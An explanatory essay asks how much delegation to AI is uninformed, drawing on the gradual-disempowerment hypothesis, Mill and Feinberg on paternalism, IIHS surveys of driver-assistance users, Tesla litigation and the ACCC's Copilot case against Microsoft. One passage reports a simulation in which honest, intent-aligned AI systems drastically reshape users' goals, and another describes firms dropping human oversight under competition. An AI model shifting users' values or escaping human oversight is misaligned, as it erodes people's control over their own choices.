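# How much delegation to AI is uninformed

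## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make a decision or take an action that a person would otherwise have made or taken. It ranges from letting a program choose which emails to show first to letting one run a company's purchasing. Some researchers worry about the combined effects of all this delegation, but they disagree about whether it would help to ensure that each person understands and wants it. The answer depends largely on how often people delegate without understanding what they are doing, which nobody has measured for AI use as a whole.

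Suppose a man gives an AI assistant access to his email and bank card and asks it to sort out a cheaper phone contract. The assistant compares offers, cancels his old contract and signs him up for a new two-year one. He chose that contract if he knew the assistant could sign contracts, knew roughly how it would pick one and was glad to hand over the chore, even if the contract turns out to be a poor one. If he thought the assistant would only list offers, then he chose to get a list, not a new contract. He may also have clicked "approve" on a page of terms without reading it, or never noticed a setting that lets the assistant pay without asking. The assistant's log would look much the same in all these cases.

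### Gradual disempowerment and the case against checks

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people lose collective influence step by step, without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues set it out in a 2025 paper, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length and endorses in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. This need is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

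Once machines do the work better or more cheaply, people are no longer needed for it. A state that lives on taxes on AI profits, for instance, has little reason to give its citizens a say. People's loss of influence in one area then spreads to others, because firms that gain from replacing people can spend the gains on lobbying for laws and promoting opinions that favour more replacement. This happens as people delegate to AI one decision at a time and, as Zvi points out, it doesn't require any AI to disobey, plot or even misunderstand its instructions.

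He describes the process in the words "we voluntarily grant them more and more power". If that is right, it seems to leave little room for a voluntariness check, which is a question, warning, explanation or required choice whose purpose is to establish that a person understands and wants a delegation. The person may still go ahead afterwards. The argument against expecting much from such checks runs as follows:

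1. A voluntariness check stops only delegation that is unwilling or uninformed.
2. Most delegation is willing and informed.
3. So voluntariness checks leave the total amount of delegation almost unchanged.

Almost by definition, a check stops only unwilling or uninformed delegation, since anyone who understands and still wants to go ahead may do so. A tiresome check might also put off a few people who understood perfectly well. The claim that most delegation is willing and informed is empirical, so analysing the concept of delegation can't settle it. It depends on what people knew and wanted when they handed something over, and it could be true of phone contracts and false of cars.

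Zvi's phrase does not settle it either. He seems to use "voluntarily" to contrast people who give power away with machines that seize it. In that sense, a man who misunderstands his AI assistant and a manager who automates her department because her competitors have automated theirs both act voluntarily. But the same essay describes a world in which those who cede control to AI win at the expense of those who keep it, so the choice to cede control is hardly free.

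"Most" is also a weaker claim than "almost unchanged". If 60% of delegation is informed, then most of it is, but the remaining 40% is still a lot. Whether a check could affect that 40% is a separate question that takes some arithmetic to answer.

### Soft and hard paternalism

The idea of stopping someone only to find out whether they know what they are doing is much older than AI. In John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a person is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks an officer or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thinks only the person himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others should warn him but not stop him. Mill makes an exception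 for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between hard and soft paternalism in *Harm to Self*. Hard paternalism allows interference to protect competent adults even from the consequences of their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism allows interference with a choice only to find out whether it is informed and voluntary, or to ensure that it is. Feinberg had already outlined the soft paternalist rule in an earlier essay, which Arneson quotes in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980). Under that rule, the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person himself when the conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it has to step in temporarily to establish whether it is.

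The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* illustrates the difference with a variant of Mill's bridge in which the man speaks only Japanese and nobody nearby can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to learn whether he knows the bridge is damaged. If he knows and wants to cross anyway, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him go. A hard paternalist might keep hold of him.

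A voluntariness check is a mild form of soft paternalism. Feinberg was writing about criminal prohibitions, which are backed by the threat of prison. A warning on a phone screen is closer to another of Mill's examples, the label on a bottle of poison. Mill would make the label compulsory, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. He would not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, since that would make legitimate purchases expensive and sometimes impossible. He did accept requiring the seller to ask what the poison is for and write down the answer. He meant this to guard against murder, but consent screens also ask a question and record the answer. A recorded answer is weak evidence that the person understood the question.

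According to Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg holds that how much understanding a choice requires depends on what is at stake. The choice has to be "voluntary enough", and the standard rises with the size of the possible harm and with how hard the harm would be to undo. A vague idea of what the assistant does might be enough for a phone contract but far too little for a pension. A researcher who sets a high standard will find more uninformed delegation than one who sets a low standard, even if both study the same people.

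Mill and Feinberg disagree about lasting handovers. Mill holds that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, because a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds what he chose at least endurable, and a slave can no longer make the later choices that would provide this evidence. Feinberg's principle, on Arneson's reading, lets people bind their future selves and waive almost any of their rights over their own lives. Most delegation to AI is unlike slavery because the person can take it back. But it often rests on a standing permission, which is one decision that lets a system take many later actions without asking again. The man with the phone contract can withdraw his assistant's access to his bank card whenever he likes, but the fact that he hasn't is evidence of his wishes only if he remembers that it has access.

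### Four defects, and pressure

Arneson lists the factors that Feinberg thinks make a choice less than fully voluntary: coercion or duress, a mistake about a relevant fact, an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking, bad reasoning, and a lack of careful consideration. Feinberg combines these on a single scale, which may be fine for deciding what the criminal law should permit but is less useful for predicting what a check would do. A warning can correct a mistake of fact, but it cannot remove the pressure of an employer's order. So it helps to separate pressure from ignorance, and to divide ignorance by what the person failed to know or notice.

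The most complete form of uninformed delegation is unawareness, where the person does not know that the delegation is happening. For example, a customer might write to his phone company for advice on tariffs and believe that a clerk picks one for him. If an AI system picks it instead, he has not decided whether to let AI make the choice.

A person misunderstands an AI system when he knows it is at work but is wrong about what it does. For example, he may think his assistant searches the whole market when it searches only the companies that pay to appear. A person can make odd choices without misunderstanding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two men who jump from a window, one because he believes he will float down and the other because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Only the first man has his facts wrong. Similarly, a user who knows the search covers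 only paying companies and doesn't care is informed, whatever one thinks of his priorities.

An unconsidered default is harder to recognise. A default is the setting that applies when a person makes no choice. If the assistant arrives with "pay without asking" switched on, and the man never considers whether it should be, his delegation is uninformed. Someone else may leave the same setting on deliberately. Pensions are a standard example in the literature on defaults. Many employers now enrol staff automatically and let them opt out, and savings rates have risen as a result. Some of the people who stay enrolled have never thought about it, some have thought about it and would have signed up anyway, and some have decided that whoever chose the default probably knows more about pensions than they do. Payroll records don't show why a person stayed enrolled. To find out, someone has to ask people,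 make them choose, or change the default and see whose enrolment changes.

Some default is also unavoidable. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" a subject of public policy, argue that any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some than others. If the setting had been off by default, many people would have left it off and kept the decision for themselves with just as little thought.

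Feinberg holds that a fully voluntary choice expresses a person's settled values, partly because the person has considered it carefully. Arneson objects that those values may include a liking for quick, impulsive decisions. Someone who has already decided not to spend time on settings menus has, in a way, considered every default he will ever meet. Anyone measuring uninformed delegation has to decide in advance whether to count him as uninformed.

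Inattention differs from an unconsidered default because the person actively approves. The man sees a page that names the two-year term and the price, and he presses the button without taking any of it in. Someone who had read every line would press the same button, so the click is weak evidence that he understood the terms.

All four defects concern what the person knew or noticed. In pressured delegation, the person understands the delegation but has no acceptable alternative. Perhaps the phone company has closed its shops and telephone line and accepts cancellations only through its AI assistant. The man may know exactly what the assistant does, dislike it, and use it anyway. The more important case, discussed later, is workers whose employers or rivals force the choice. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots that speak like caring companions, makes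 a similar distinction. One of its categories covers people whose decision-making is impaired, under pressure, or in danger of passing to the system altogether, and the signs it lists for that category include delegating consequential choices.

Xu and colleagues also argue that vulnerability depends on the situation rather than the kind of person, since the same user can be vulnerable in one conversation and not in the next. Being uninformed is similar. Someone may read one contract closely in the morning and approve another without reading it at midnight, so we should count uninformed delegations rather than sort people into the informed and the uninformed.

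Regret is a poor test of whether a choice was uninformed. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking because they like how it looks, knowing that older smokers tend to regret starting. On Feinberg's view, their choice is voluntary enough that a soft paternalist has no grounds for overriding it for the sake of their future selves. By the same reasoning, a man who comes to hate his phone contract may have been well informed when he let an AI assistant pick it. Whether he was depends on what he knew at the time and what he would have chosen then had he known more.

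### How much a check can remove

The effect of a check on the total depends on three fractions. The uninformed share is the fraction of delegations, in a stated count, that are uninformed. The catch rate is the fraction of those uninformed delegations in which the check makes the person understand and consider the choice. The reversal rate is the fraction of people so informed who then keep the decision for themselves. The proportion of all delegation that the check removes is their product:

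reduction in delegation = uninformed share × catch rate × reversal rate

In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people are each about to delegate something to AI, and 400 of these delegations are uninformed. A check catches half of the 400, so 200 people now understand what they are about to hand over. A quarter of them, 50 people, decide not to delegate. The total falls from 1,000 to 950, a reduction of 5%, which matches the formula's result of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05.

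In this example most delegation is informed and the total barely changes, which fits the argument against checks. But the small change depends as much on how many uninformed people the check catches, and how many of those then reverse, as on the uninformed share. If the check had caught all 400 uninformed people and they had all then made their decisions themselves, the total would have fallen by 40%. If 900 of the 1,000 had been uninformed, but the check had caught one in ten of them and one in ten of those had reversed, only 9 delegations would have disappeared, less than 1% of the total. So whether most delegation is informed does not determine whether checks change the total much.

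The makeup of the total also matters. Of the 950 delegations left in the first example, 600 were informed from the start, 150 became informed because of the check, and 200 remain uninformed. The uninformed share has fallen from 40% to about 21%. A soft paternalist could reasonably call this a success, since the aim was to make choices informed and many more now are. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would still see 950 out of 1,000 decisions going to machines.

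The formula leaves out people who learn something and delegate more. Suppose a woman books her own train tickets because she believes an assistant would need to read all her email to do it. She then learns from an explanation that it would see only her travel bookings, and she hands the job over. If the explanation that led 50 people to keep their decisions also led 50 people like her to give theirs up, the total would be back at 1,000. If it led 80 to give theirs up, the total would be 1,030. A warning that appears only after someone has started to delegate will rarely reach people like her, but a public information campaign could reach many of them. Accurate information moves people toward what they would want if they understood the system, and for a good system that may well be more delegation.

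The fractions in the formula must also describe the same people. A reversal rate measured among laboratory volunteers may be a poor estimate for employees under a deadline. Someone who is both uninformed and under pressure may still delegate after learning all the relevant facts.

### Would good advice be enough?

Some critics of the gradual disempowerment hypothesis expect informed people to resist much more than the argument against checks allows. They assume that AI is honest, capable and aligned, meaning here that it reliably does what its user intends. They expect people to ask such an AI for advice. Shareholders, board members and politicians in particular will want to know whether a proposed change would take away their power, and if the AI tells them it would, they will do something else. On this view, ordinary selfishness is enough to produce resistance without noble motives or large-scale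 coordination, provided people bother to ask.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a more favorable view of delegation. It argues that withholding decisions from aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It also suggests that society might be able to deal with problems as they emerge. If this is right, a low reversal rate could be good news.

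Relying on advice is risky if the adviser may change what people want. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) simulates people who interact repeatedly with AI systems that are truthful, do not coerce anyone and pursue what their users intend. When the AI could affect the simulated people's values, it could change their goals drastically, even where its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. The simulated people are simple learning programs, so the result shows that such changes are possible but not how common they are. If something like this happens to real users, a voluntariness check would count their consent as sincere and informed even though the system had helped to create the wish behind it.

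Defenders of the hypothesis put more weight on competition. Two firms might have equally good AI systems. The people at one tell their AI to make the firm as strong as possible by the end of the week. The people at the other give the same instruction but add that humans must remain in charge. If only the stronger firm survives the week, it will probably be the one without that condition, and its people will no longer be running it, even if they understood what they were doing. Zvi similarly argues that if laws required human oversight of important decisions, overseers who argued with the AI or slowed it down would likely be replaced.

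The critics ask why only one firm should survive, since a firm that pays something to keep its people in charge might just grow a little more slowly. They add that humans can keep power even if an AI makes all of a firm's decisions, so long as human owners still decide how to spend the profits. The defenders answer that individual prudence does not solve problems that people can only solve together. If several countries in an arms race each had an honest AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might lock their countries into ever more elaborate threats and commitments. Whether such problems get easier or harder when everybody becomes more intelligent at once is an open question, and at least some of the defenders admit they are unsure.

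In the formula, an honest and capable adviser would raise the catch rate, perhaps to nearly one. The critics expect the reversal rate to be high too wherever the handover would actually take power from people. If the defenders are right about competition, the reversal rate would stay close to zero, because the manager, though now fully informed, would still have the same rivals. She would need some assurance that they would also hold back, and Zvi thinks coordination on that scale would be extremely hard.

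## Drivers who misjudge what driver-assistance systems do

Cars provide some of the best evidence of how people misunderstand a machine they have chosen to use. Many owners have driven with the same driver-assistance system for years, and researchers have asked them what they believe about it. Their answers can be checked against the carmaker's instructions.

These systems offer partial automation, or Level 2 on an engineering scale that runs from 0 (the human does everything) to 5 (the car drives itself under all conditions). Most combine two features, according to *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by car insurers. Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed and slows to keep a distance from the car ahead. Lane centering steers continuously to keep the car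 in the middle of its lane.

The driver still has to watch the road constantly and be ready to brake or steer at once, because the system may drift out of the lane, miss an object ahead or suddenly stop steering. General Motors' Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel under certain conditions, but they must still watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot and the most-studied version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

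Suppose a woman on a highway switches on Autopilot and answers a text message because she believes the car will brake for anything in front of it. She meant to hand over the steering and speed, but she has also handed over watching for hazards, which the system can't reliably do. Her delegation is based on a misunderstanding. A man in the next lane also answers a text, but he is informed, if reckless, because he knows his car might miss a stopped truck and takes the chance. A camera above the road would record the same behaviour in both cars, so the footage alone couldn't show which driver was uninformed.

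### What the names suggest

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by phone about what the names of driver-assistance systems led them to expect. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) analyses the answers. Each driver heard two of five names, chosen at random, without the brand or a description, and said whether particular behaviours would be safe while the system was running. Of those who heard "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel and 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). For hands-off driving, the figures were 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Super Cruise (InsideEVs, *IIHS: Consumers Can Overestimate Driver-Assist Like Tesla's Autopilot*).

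Each driver heard a randomly assigned name, so the gap probably comes from the names themselves. But few of these drivers had ever delegated driving to such a system, so their answers can't show what share of delegation is uninformed. Some also underestimated what a system was designed to do. Only about a quarter of those who heard the name Super Cruise thought hands-free driving would be safe with it, although it was the only one of the three systems built for that.

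### What regular users believe

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a second IIHS survey, this time of people who used the systems. It covered 604 US owners, reached by phone and online between January and November 2021: 200 with Super Cruise, 202 with ProPILOT Assist and 202 with Autopilot. The survey excluded owners who never or almost never switched the system on. The questions included whether owners ever felt comfortable letting the vehicle drive itself without their supervision. Owners also said which activities on a list they did, and which they believed were safe, with the system on and with it off.

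| Share of owners who ... | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| are comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| think texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| think texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| text at least sometimes with the system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| text at least sometimes with the system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
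| think it safe, with the system on, to look away for more than a few seconds | 76% | 27% | 36% |
| do so at least sometimes with the system on | 54% | 22% | 44% |

The IIHS described the people in the top row as comfortable treating their vehicles as fully self-driving, but the question asked only whether they *ever* felt comfortable doing so. When Mueller and colleagues asked on which roads, most of these owners named highways with free-flowing traffic. Fewer named other roads, though among the Autopilot owners who were comfortable, 51% included major roads with traffic lights and 43% included low-speed local roads.

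Comfort is also a poor measure of belief. Plenty of people feel comfortable driving above the speed limit without thinking that the law or the car's design allows for it. The questions about safety are a better measure, especially when compared with the answers for driving with the system off. Hardly anyone thinks texting is safe in ordinary driving, so the 60% of Super Cruise owners who think it is safe with the system on probably believe, wrongly, that the system makes it safe.

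Experience had not corrected these owners' mistakes. Nearly half of the Super Cruise owners and 59% of the Autopilot owners had had their cars for more than two years. Forty-eight percent of Autopilot owners, and about a quarter of the others, said that the car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly.

### False belief and knowing misuse

The table gives a rough way to separate drivers like the woman on the highway from drivers like the man beside her. Among Autopilot owners, 44% text with the system on, but only 32% think this is safe. So at least 12% of owners, more than a quarter of those who text, don't believe it is safe and know they are taking a risk. For ProPILOT Assist, the gap is 5 percentage points, again about a quarter of those who text.

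These figures are minimums. Some owners who think texting is safe may never do it, and for each of them, one more of the owners who text could be knowingly misusing the system. More Super Cruise owners think texting is safe than do it, so their percentages are consistent with no knowing misuse or with quite a lot.

Mueller and colleagues note that they could not separate the effect of each system's design from the kind of person who buys the car, so their results don't show that Super Cruise's design causes the most misunderstanding. Most Cadillac owners in the sample were over 55 and answered by phone, while the Tesla owners were younger and mostly answered online, where people may admit to different things. Still, a gap as large as 14% to 60% makes it hard to give a single rate of misunderstanding for "partial automation".

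Owners who call texting "safe" may also mean different things by it. One might be thinking of a two-word reply in a traffic jam. Another might know that the manual forbids texting and roughly how often the system fails, and still judge the risk small enough to count as safe. This second owner would be informed, while someone who had never heard that the system can miss a stopped vehicle would not. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask what each owner thinks the car will do in a particular situation, and then what they would do if they learned that it wouldn't do that.

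### Tesla in front of courts and regulators

Marketing may be one source of such beliefs. In a 2016 video, Tesla used on-screen text to tell viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts. The IIHS also mentions television commercials for Super Cruise in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

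The best-documented example of one driver's beliefs about Autopilot is *Benavides v. Tesla*. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla's instructions warned against using Autopilot on that kind of road, and McGee was pressing the accelerator.

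Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom found that the warnings in the owner's manual seemed unambiguous, but she let the plaintiffs argue that the warnings were too hard to access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025). She also let them argue that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where it was not designed to work and because it did too little to keep them attentive. In August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, according to Fintool's *Tesla $243 Million Autopilot Verdict Upheld*. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending that autumn.

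The parties still dispute what McGee believed. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that he knew the car was not fully self-driving, would not stop for a stop sign and required him to keep his eyes on the road. It also said he had never opened the manual or heard the statements by Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, that the plaintiffs' lawyers emphasized at trial. On this account, he knowingly misused the system. The plaintiffs respond that the jury heard enough to conclude that he was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

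Both sides could be right, because a driver may know that he must watch the road and still overestimate how well the car will cope when he doesn't. Such a driver is mistaken about a relevant fact. The verdict does not establish whether McGee misunderstood anything, since a jury could find the design defective even if he had understood everything.

Misleading marketing also does not show that a given buyer was misled. An appeals court in San Francisco recently overturned a decision that let thousands of California buyers bring a class action against Tesla over its claims about self-driving hardware. The judges reasoned that buyers had seen different things before buying and that nobody had to visit Tesla's Autopilot page to buy a car, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Tòa phúc thẩm Mỹ hủy quyết định cho phép kiện tập thể*, a Vietnamese news report on the ruling. Calculating the share of uninformed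 buyers from the content of Tesla's advertising would run into the same problem.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading the public with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It did not need to show what any individual buyer had believed. In December 2025 it announced that Tesla had broken state law and could lose its licence to sell cars there for 30 days. Tesla then dropped the word "Autopilot" from its marketing in the state. By February 2026 it had avoided the suspension, Claims Journal reported.

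The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, focused on drivers' attention instead. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars because Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. It issued a software update with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. It has since stepped up a separate investigation into what Tesla's system can detect in poor visibility, which Electrek says covers 3.2 million vehicles.

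### Informing drivers and making them look up

The recall relied on alerts, which can work whether or not the driver understands the system, whereas a training course or a better name for the system can work only by changing what the driver believes.

The IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos filmed from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked them to say, from the dashboard display, whether cruise control and lane centering were active, and if not, why not. Half of them first received a short introduction to the icons. Most of the untrained volunteers struggled to tell when lane centering had switched off, while many of the trained ones got it right. But even the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why. Most people in both groups also failed to understand what was happening when a vehicle ahead was still too far away for the system to detect.

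In the formula's terms, this training's catch rate was well above zero for one misunderstanding and close to zero for another. The volunteers only watched videos, so the experiment can't show whether they would have driven differently.

Clearer names might help too. In Teoh's survey, people who heard a name other than "Autopilot" were less likely to think that risky behaviour was safe. But a name that prevents a false impression in someone who knows nothing else about a system may do little for an owner who has watched it steer for two years. Descriptive labels have had mixed results. *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* compared a new set of consumer labels with the engineers' scale from 0 to 5 and found that, with either, people could distinguish the extremes best. It suggests telling people only whether they are "driving", as they are with partial automation, or "riding".

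Attention reminders are alerts that sound or light up when the car detects that the driver's hands or eyes have wandered. They carry some information, but they repeat and escalate until the driver responds. Most owners in the survey by Mueller and colleagues had received one, and most of those had been doing something else at the time. Of these owners, 36% of Autopilot users and 34% of ProPILOT Assist users said they now did such things less often, compared with only 7% of Super Cruise users. But 19% of Autopilot users and 10% of users of each of the other two systems said they did them *more* often. Mueller and colleagues suspect that drivers learn how long they can look away before the alerts escalate.

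A few owners had found ways round the alerts, such as strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel so that the sensor would register a hand. These drivers know what the carmaker wants and have decided against it, and they would probably disregard a better explanation too. Most owners liked the reminders, and more than half in each group called them extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention. That opinion is about drivers in general, so it is compatible with the finding that about 83% of interrupted Super Cruise users reported doing neither more nor less of what they had been doing.

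Autopilot and Super Cruise can also temporarily lock out drivers who ignore the reminders. About 40% of their users said the system had shut off and would not restart while they were driving. Of these, 70% of Super Cruise users and 62% of Autopilot users said they knew why. The others did not know what they had done wrong, although some may have mistaken an ordinary deactivation for a lockout.

McGee's car had locked him out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, once on the drive that ended in the crash. Each time, he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, which Tesla called speculative. By Tesla's count, the car also gave him one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. If he didn't understand by then that he was supposed to watch the road, another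 lockout probably wouldn't have taught him. But a longer one might have prevented the crash, because he would have had to steer.

Carmakers can also have the driver share the steering. ProPILOT Assist stays on when the driver steers within the lane, while Autopilot's lane centering switches off and Super Cruise's pauses. Mueller and colleagues think this shared steering may be one reason so few ProPILOT Assist owners treat their cars as self-driving. The survey can't confirm this because the owners of the three systems differ in too many other ways.

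### The uninformed share among these drivers

If each owner counts once, the uninformed share depends heavily on which mistake is measured. Across the three groups, about 35% of the 604 owners think texting is safe with the system on. About 46% think it is safe to look away for more than a few seconds, but only 13% think it is safe to watch videos. The share is 36% based on the question about comfort, though this includes some people who know better.

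A third is therefore a reasonable central estimate of the share of regular users who misjudged their system in 2021, though anything from an eighth to nearly a half is defensible. Based on the texting question, the share would be 14% for ProPILOT Assist and 60% for Super Cruise. The sample had equal numbers of each system's owners, although the systems are not equally common on the road. Counting trips instead of drivers would give more weight to people who drive more. Most of these owners were also early buyers of a new technology.

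On these figures, most owners were informed about the particular risk, as the argument against checks supposes, but a large minority were not. We don't know how many of that minority would have chosen differently, because none of these studies corrected the owners' beliefs and then followed them on the road. The number would also depend on what is counted as a different choice. A driver who learns that Autopilot can miss a stopped truck may well keep using it but start watching the road. He no longer delegates the watching, which is what matters for safety, but a count of trips with Autopilot switched on would show no change.

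There are two reasons not to apply the figure of a third to AI assistants. Partial automation does one job, and the carmaker specifies what the driver must do while it runs. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank card does many jobs, and what its user has to supervise depends on the task and the permissions granted, so there may be no single belief to test. Inattention is also harder to detect with an assistant, because a car can check where the driver is looking, while software that asks for approval usually registers only the click.

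Misunderstanding might be more common among users of AI assistants than among drivers, because drivers have unusually good reasons and opportunities to learn what their systems do. Their lives are at stake, and they find out within seconds when the car drifts out of its lane. Someone whose assistant picked a poor phone contract may find out months later or never. But a lower-stakes choice requires less understanding to count as voluntary enough, so some of these users' misunderstandings would not make their delegation uninformed.

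## AI features added or switched on by default

Some companies add AI features to products people already pay for, so customers get them without doing anything, unlike Autopilot, which a driver has to switch on. Microsoft did this in Australia with Copilot, its AI assistant, which can draft and edit documents, analyse data and do routine tasks. The country's consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), took Microsoft to court over what the company told subscribers, so the emails, dates and prices are public.

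### What Microsoft told its subscribers

Microsoft 365 Personal is a home subscription to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. The Family version covers up to six people. On 31 October 2024, Microsoft announced in a blog post that it was adding Copilot to both plans in Australia and raising their prices. The annual price of Personal went from A$109 to A$159, and that of Family from A$139 to A$179. Subscribers with automatic renewal would start paying the new price at their next renewal unless they acted.

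The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which set out its claims at the start of the case, describes two emails. Microsoft sent the first to about 2.7 million subscribers between the end of October 2024 and the end of January 2025, at least 30 days before each person's renewal. In it, Microsoft gave early access to AI features as one reason for the higher price and said it would charge that price unless the subscriber cancelled or turned off recurring billing. The second email, sent seven days before renewal, again presented cancelling as the way to avoid the charge.

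Subscribers could also switch to Microsoft's "Classic" plans, which had the same apps at the old price, without Copilot. Microsoft did not mention these plans in either email, in the blog post or on the pages where it sold the subscriptions. To find them, a subscriber had to open the subscriptions section of their account, select "Cancel subscription" and continue to the next page, according to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*. The regulator learned about the Classic plans largely from consumers who had got that far and reported what they saw.

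Suppose a woman bought a year of Personal in April 2024 for $109. She reads the first email in January and the second in April, so she knows that Copilot is coming, what it will cost and how to cancel. She needs Word, so she lets the subscription renew at $159. Unlike someone who clicks "approve" without reading the terms, she read both emails carefully, but they left out a fact she needed.

### A mistake about the alternatives

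The woman understands what Copilot does, but she wrongly thinks she must either accept it or give up the programs she relies on. This makes her case easy to confuse with pressure. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, pointed out that the bundle has few substitutes and that many people would not cancel it lightly. If a researcher asked the woman why she had accepted Copilot, she might well answer that she had no choice. The researcher would then record her as pressured, although one more sentence in the email, telling her about the alternative, would have relieved the pressure. People who report having no alternative may simply not have heard of one, and a check could tell them about it.

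Microsoft sent the first email to 2.7 million people, but that isn't the number who were uninformed. Some presumably found the Classic plan when they started to cancel, and others may have read about it on Reddit, where subscribers were discussing the change. Some wanted Copilot and would have paid for it anyway. Others never opened either email and noticed the new price on a bank statement, if at all. Nobody has published the size of any of these groups.

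### What Microsoft concedes and what it disputes

The ACCC filed its case on 27 October 2025, and Microsoft apologised ten days later. Microsoft (2025) wrote that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription", and offered refunds to people who switched. The law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the apology and refund offer were not a settlement, and the ACCC continued to seek penalties and compensation.

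Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) summarises. The company disputes the ACCC's conclusions but admits that it raised the prices, that it sent the emails with the wording the ACCC quotes, and that neither the emails nor the October blog post mentioned the Classic plans.

Microsoft argues that people who subscribe to software expect it to change, and that Copilot was the kind of addition they were already paying for. It thus treats the subscription as a standing permission. This argument has some merit, since few people want to approve each new feature in a word processor. But Microsoft also says that, apart from currency adjustments, it had never raised the price of these plans in Australia since introducing them there in about 2013 and 2014. Subscribers therefore had little reason to think they had agreed in advance to a new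 assistant and a 45% price rise.

Microsoft also describes Classic as a "retention offer", a deal for customers who are about to leave. It says Classic was a static product that would get no further AI updates and would eventually be discontinued. Companies don't usually advertise such deals to everyone, and whether this one was different matters a good deal to the court. The question matters much less for estimating the uninformed share, because a subscriber who would have taken Classic if she had known about it was missing a fact that would have changed her choice.

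Finally, Microsoft points to information that subscribers could have found themselves. Both emails mentioned managing the subscription as well as cancelling it. In January 2025 Microsoft also published a support article and a blog post explaining that existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time. Both were published too late for anyone who had renewed in December. They would also have reached only people who went looking, and subscribers who believed they had only two options had no reason to look for a third.

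Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle, because Australian courts judge a message by the overall impression it would give an ordinary, reasonable reader. As in California's case over the name "Autopilot", the regulator can win without showing what any particular customer believed, so a judgment against Microsoft would not show how many people it had misled. The case was still undecided in July 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Is consumer law becoming the ACCC's tool of choice against Big Tech?*, listed Microsoft among the targets of the regulator's 20 active consumer-law cases.

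Regulators in Italy and the United Kingdom are investigating similar complaints. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is looking at whether customers had the information they needed before they renewed, and has reached no conclusions.

### The refund as an accidental check

The email that came with Microsoft's apology did much of what a voluntariness check is supposed to do by presenting two options side by side. Subscribers could do nothing and stay on the plan with Copilot, or switch to Classic by 31 December 2025 and be refunded the difference in price since their first renewal after 30 November 2024. The number who switched would be the closest figure to a reversal rate from any case of bundled AI.

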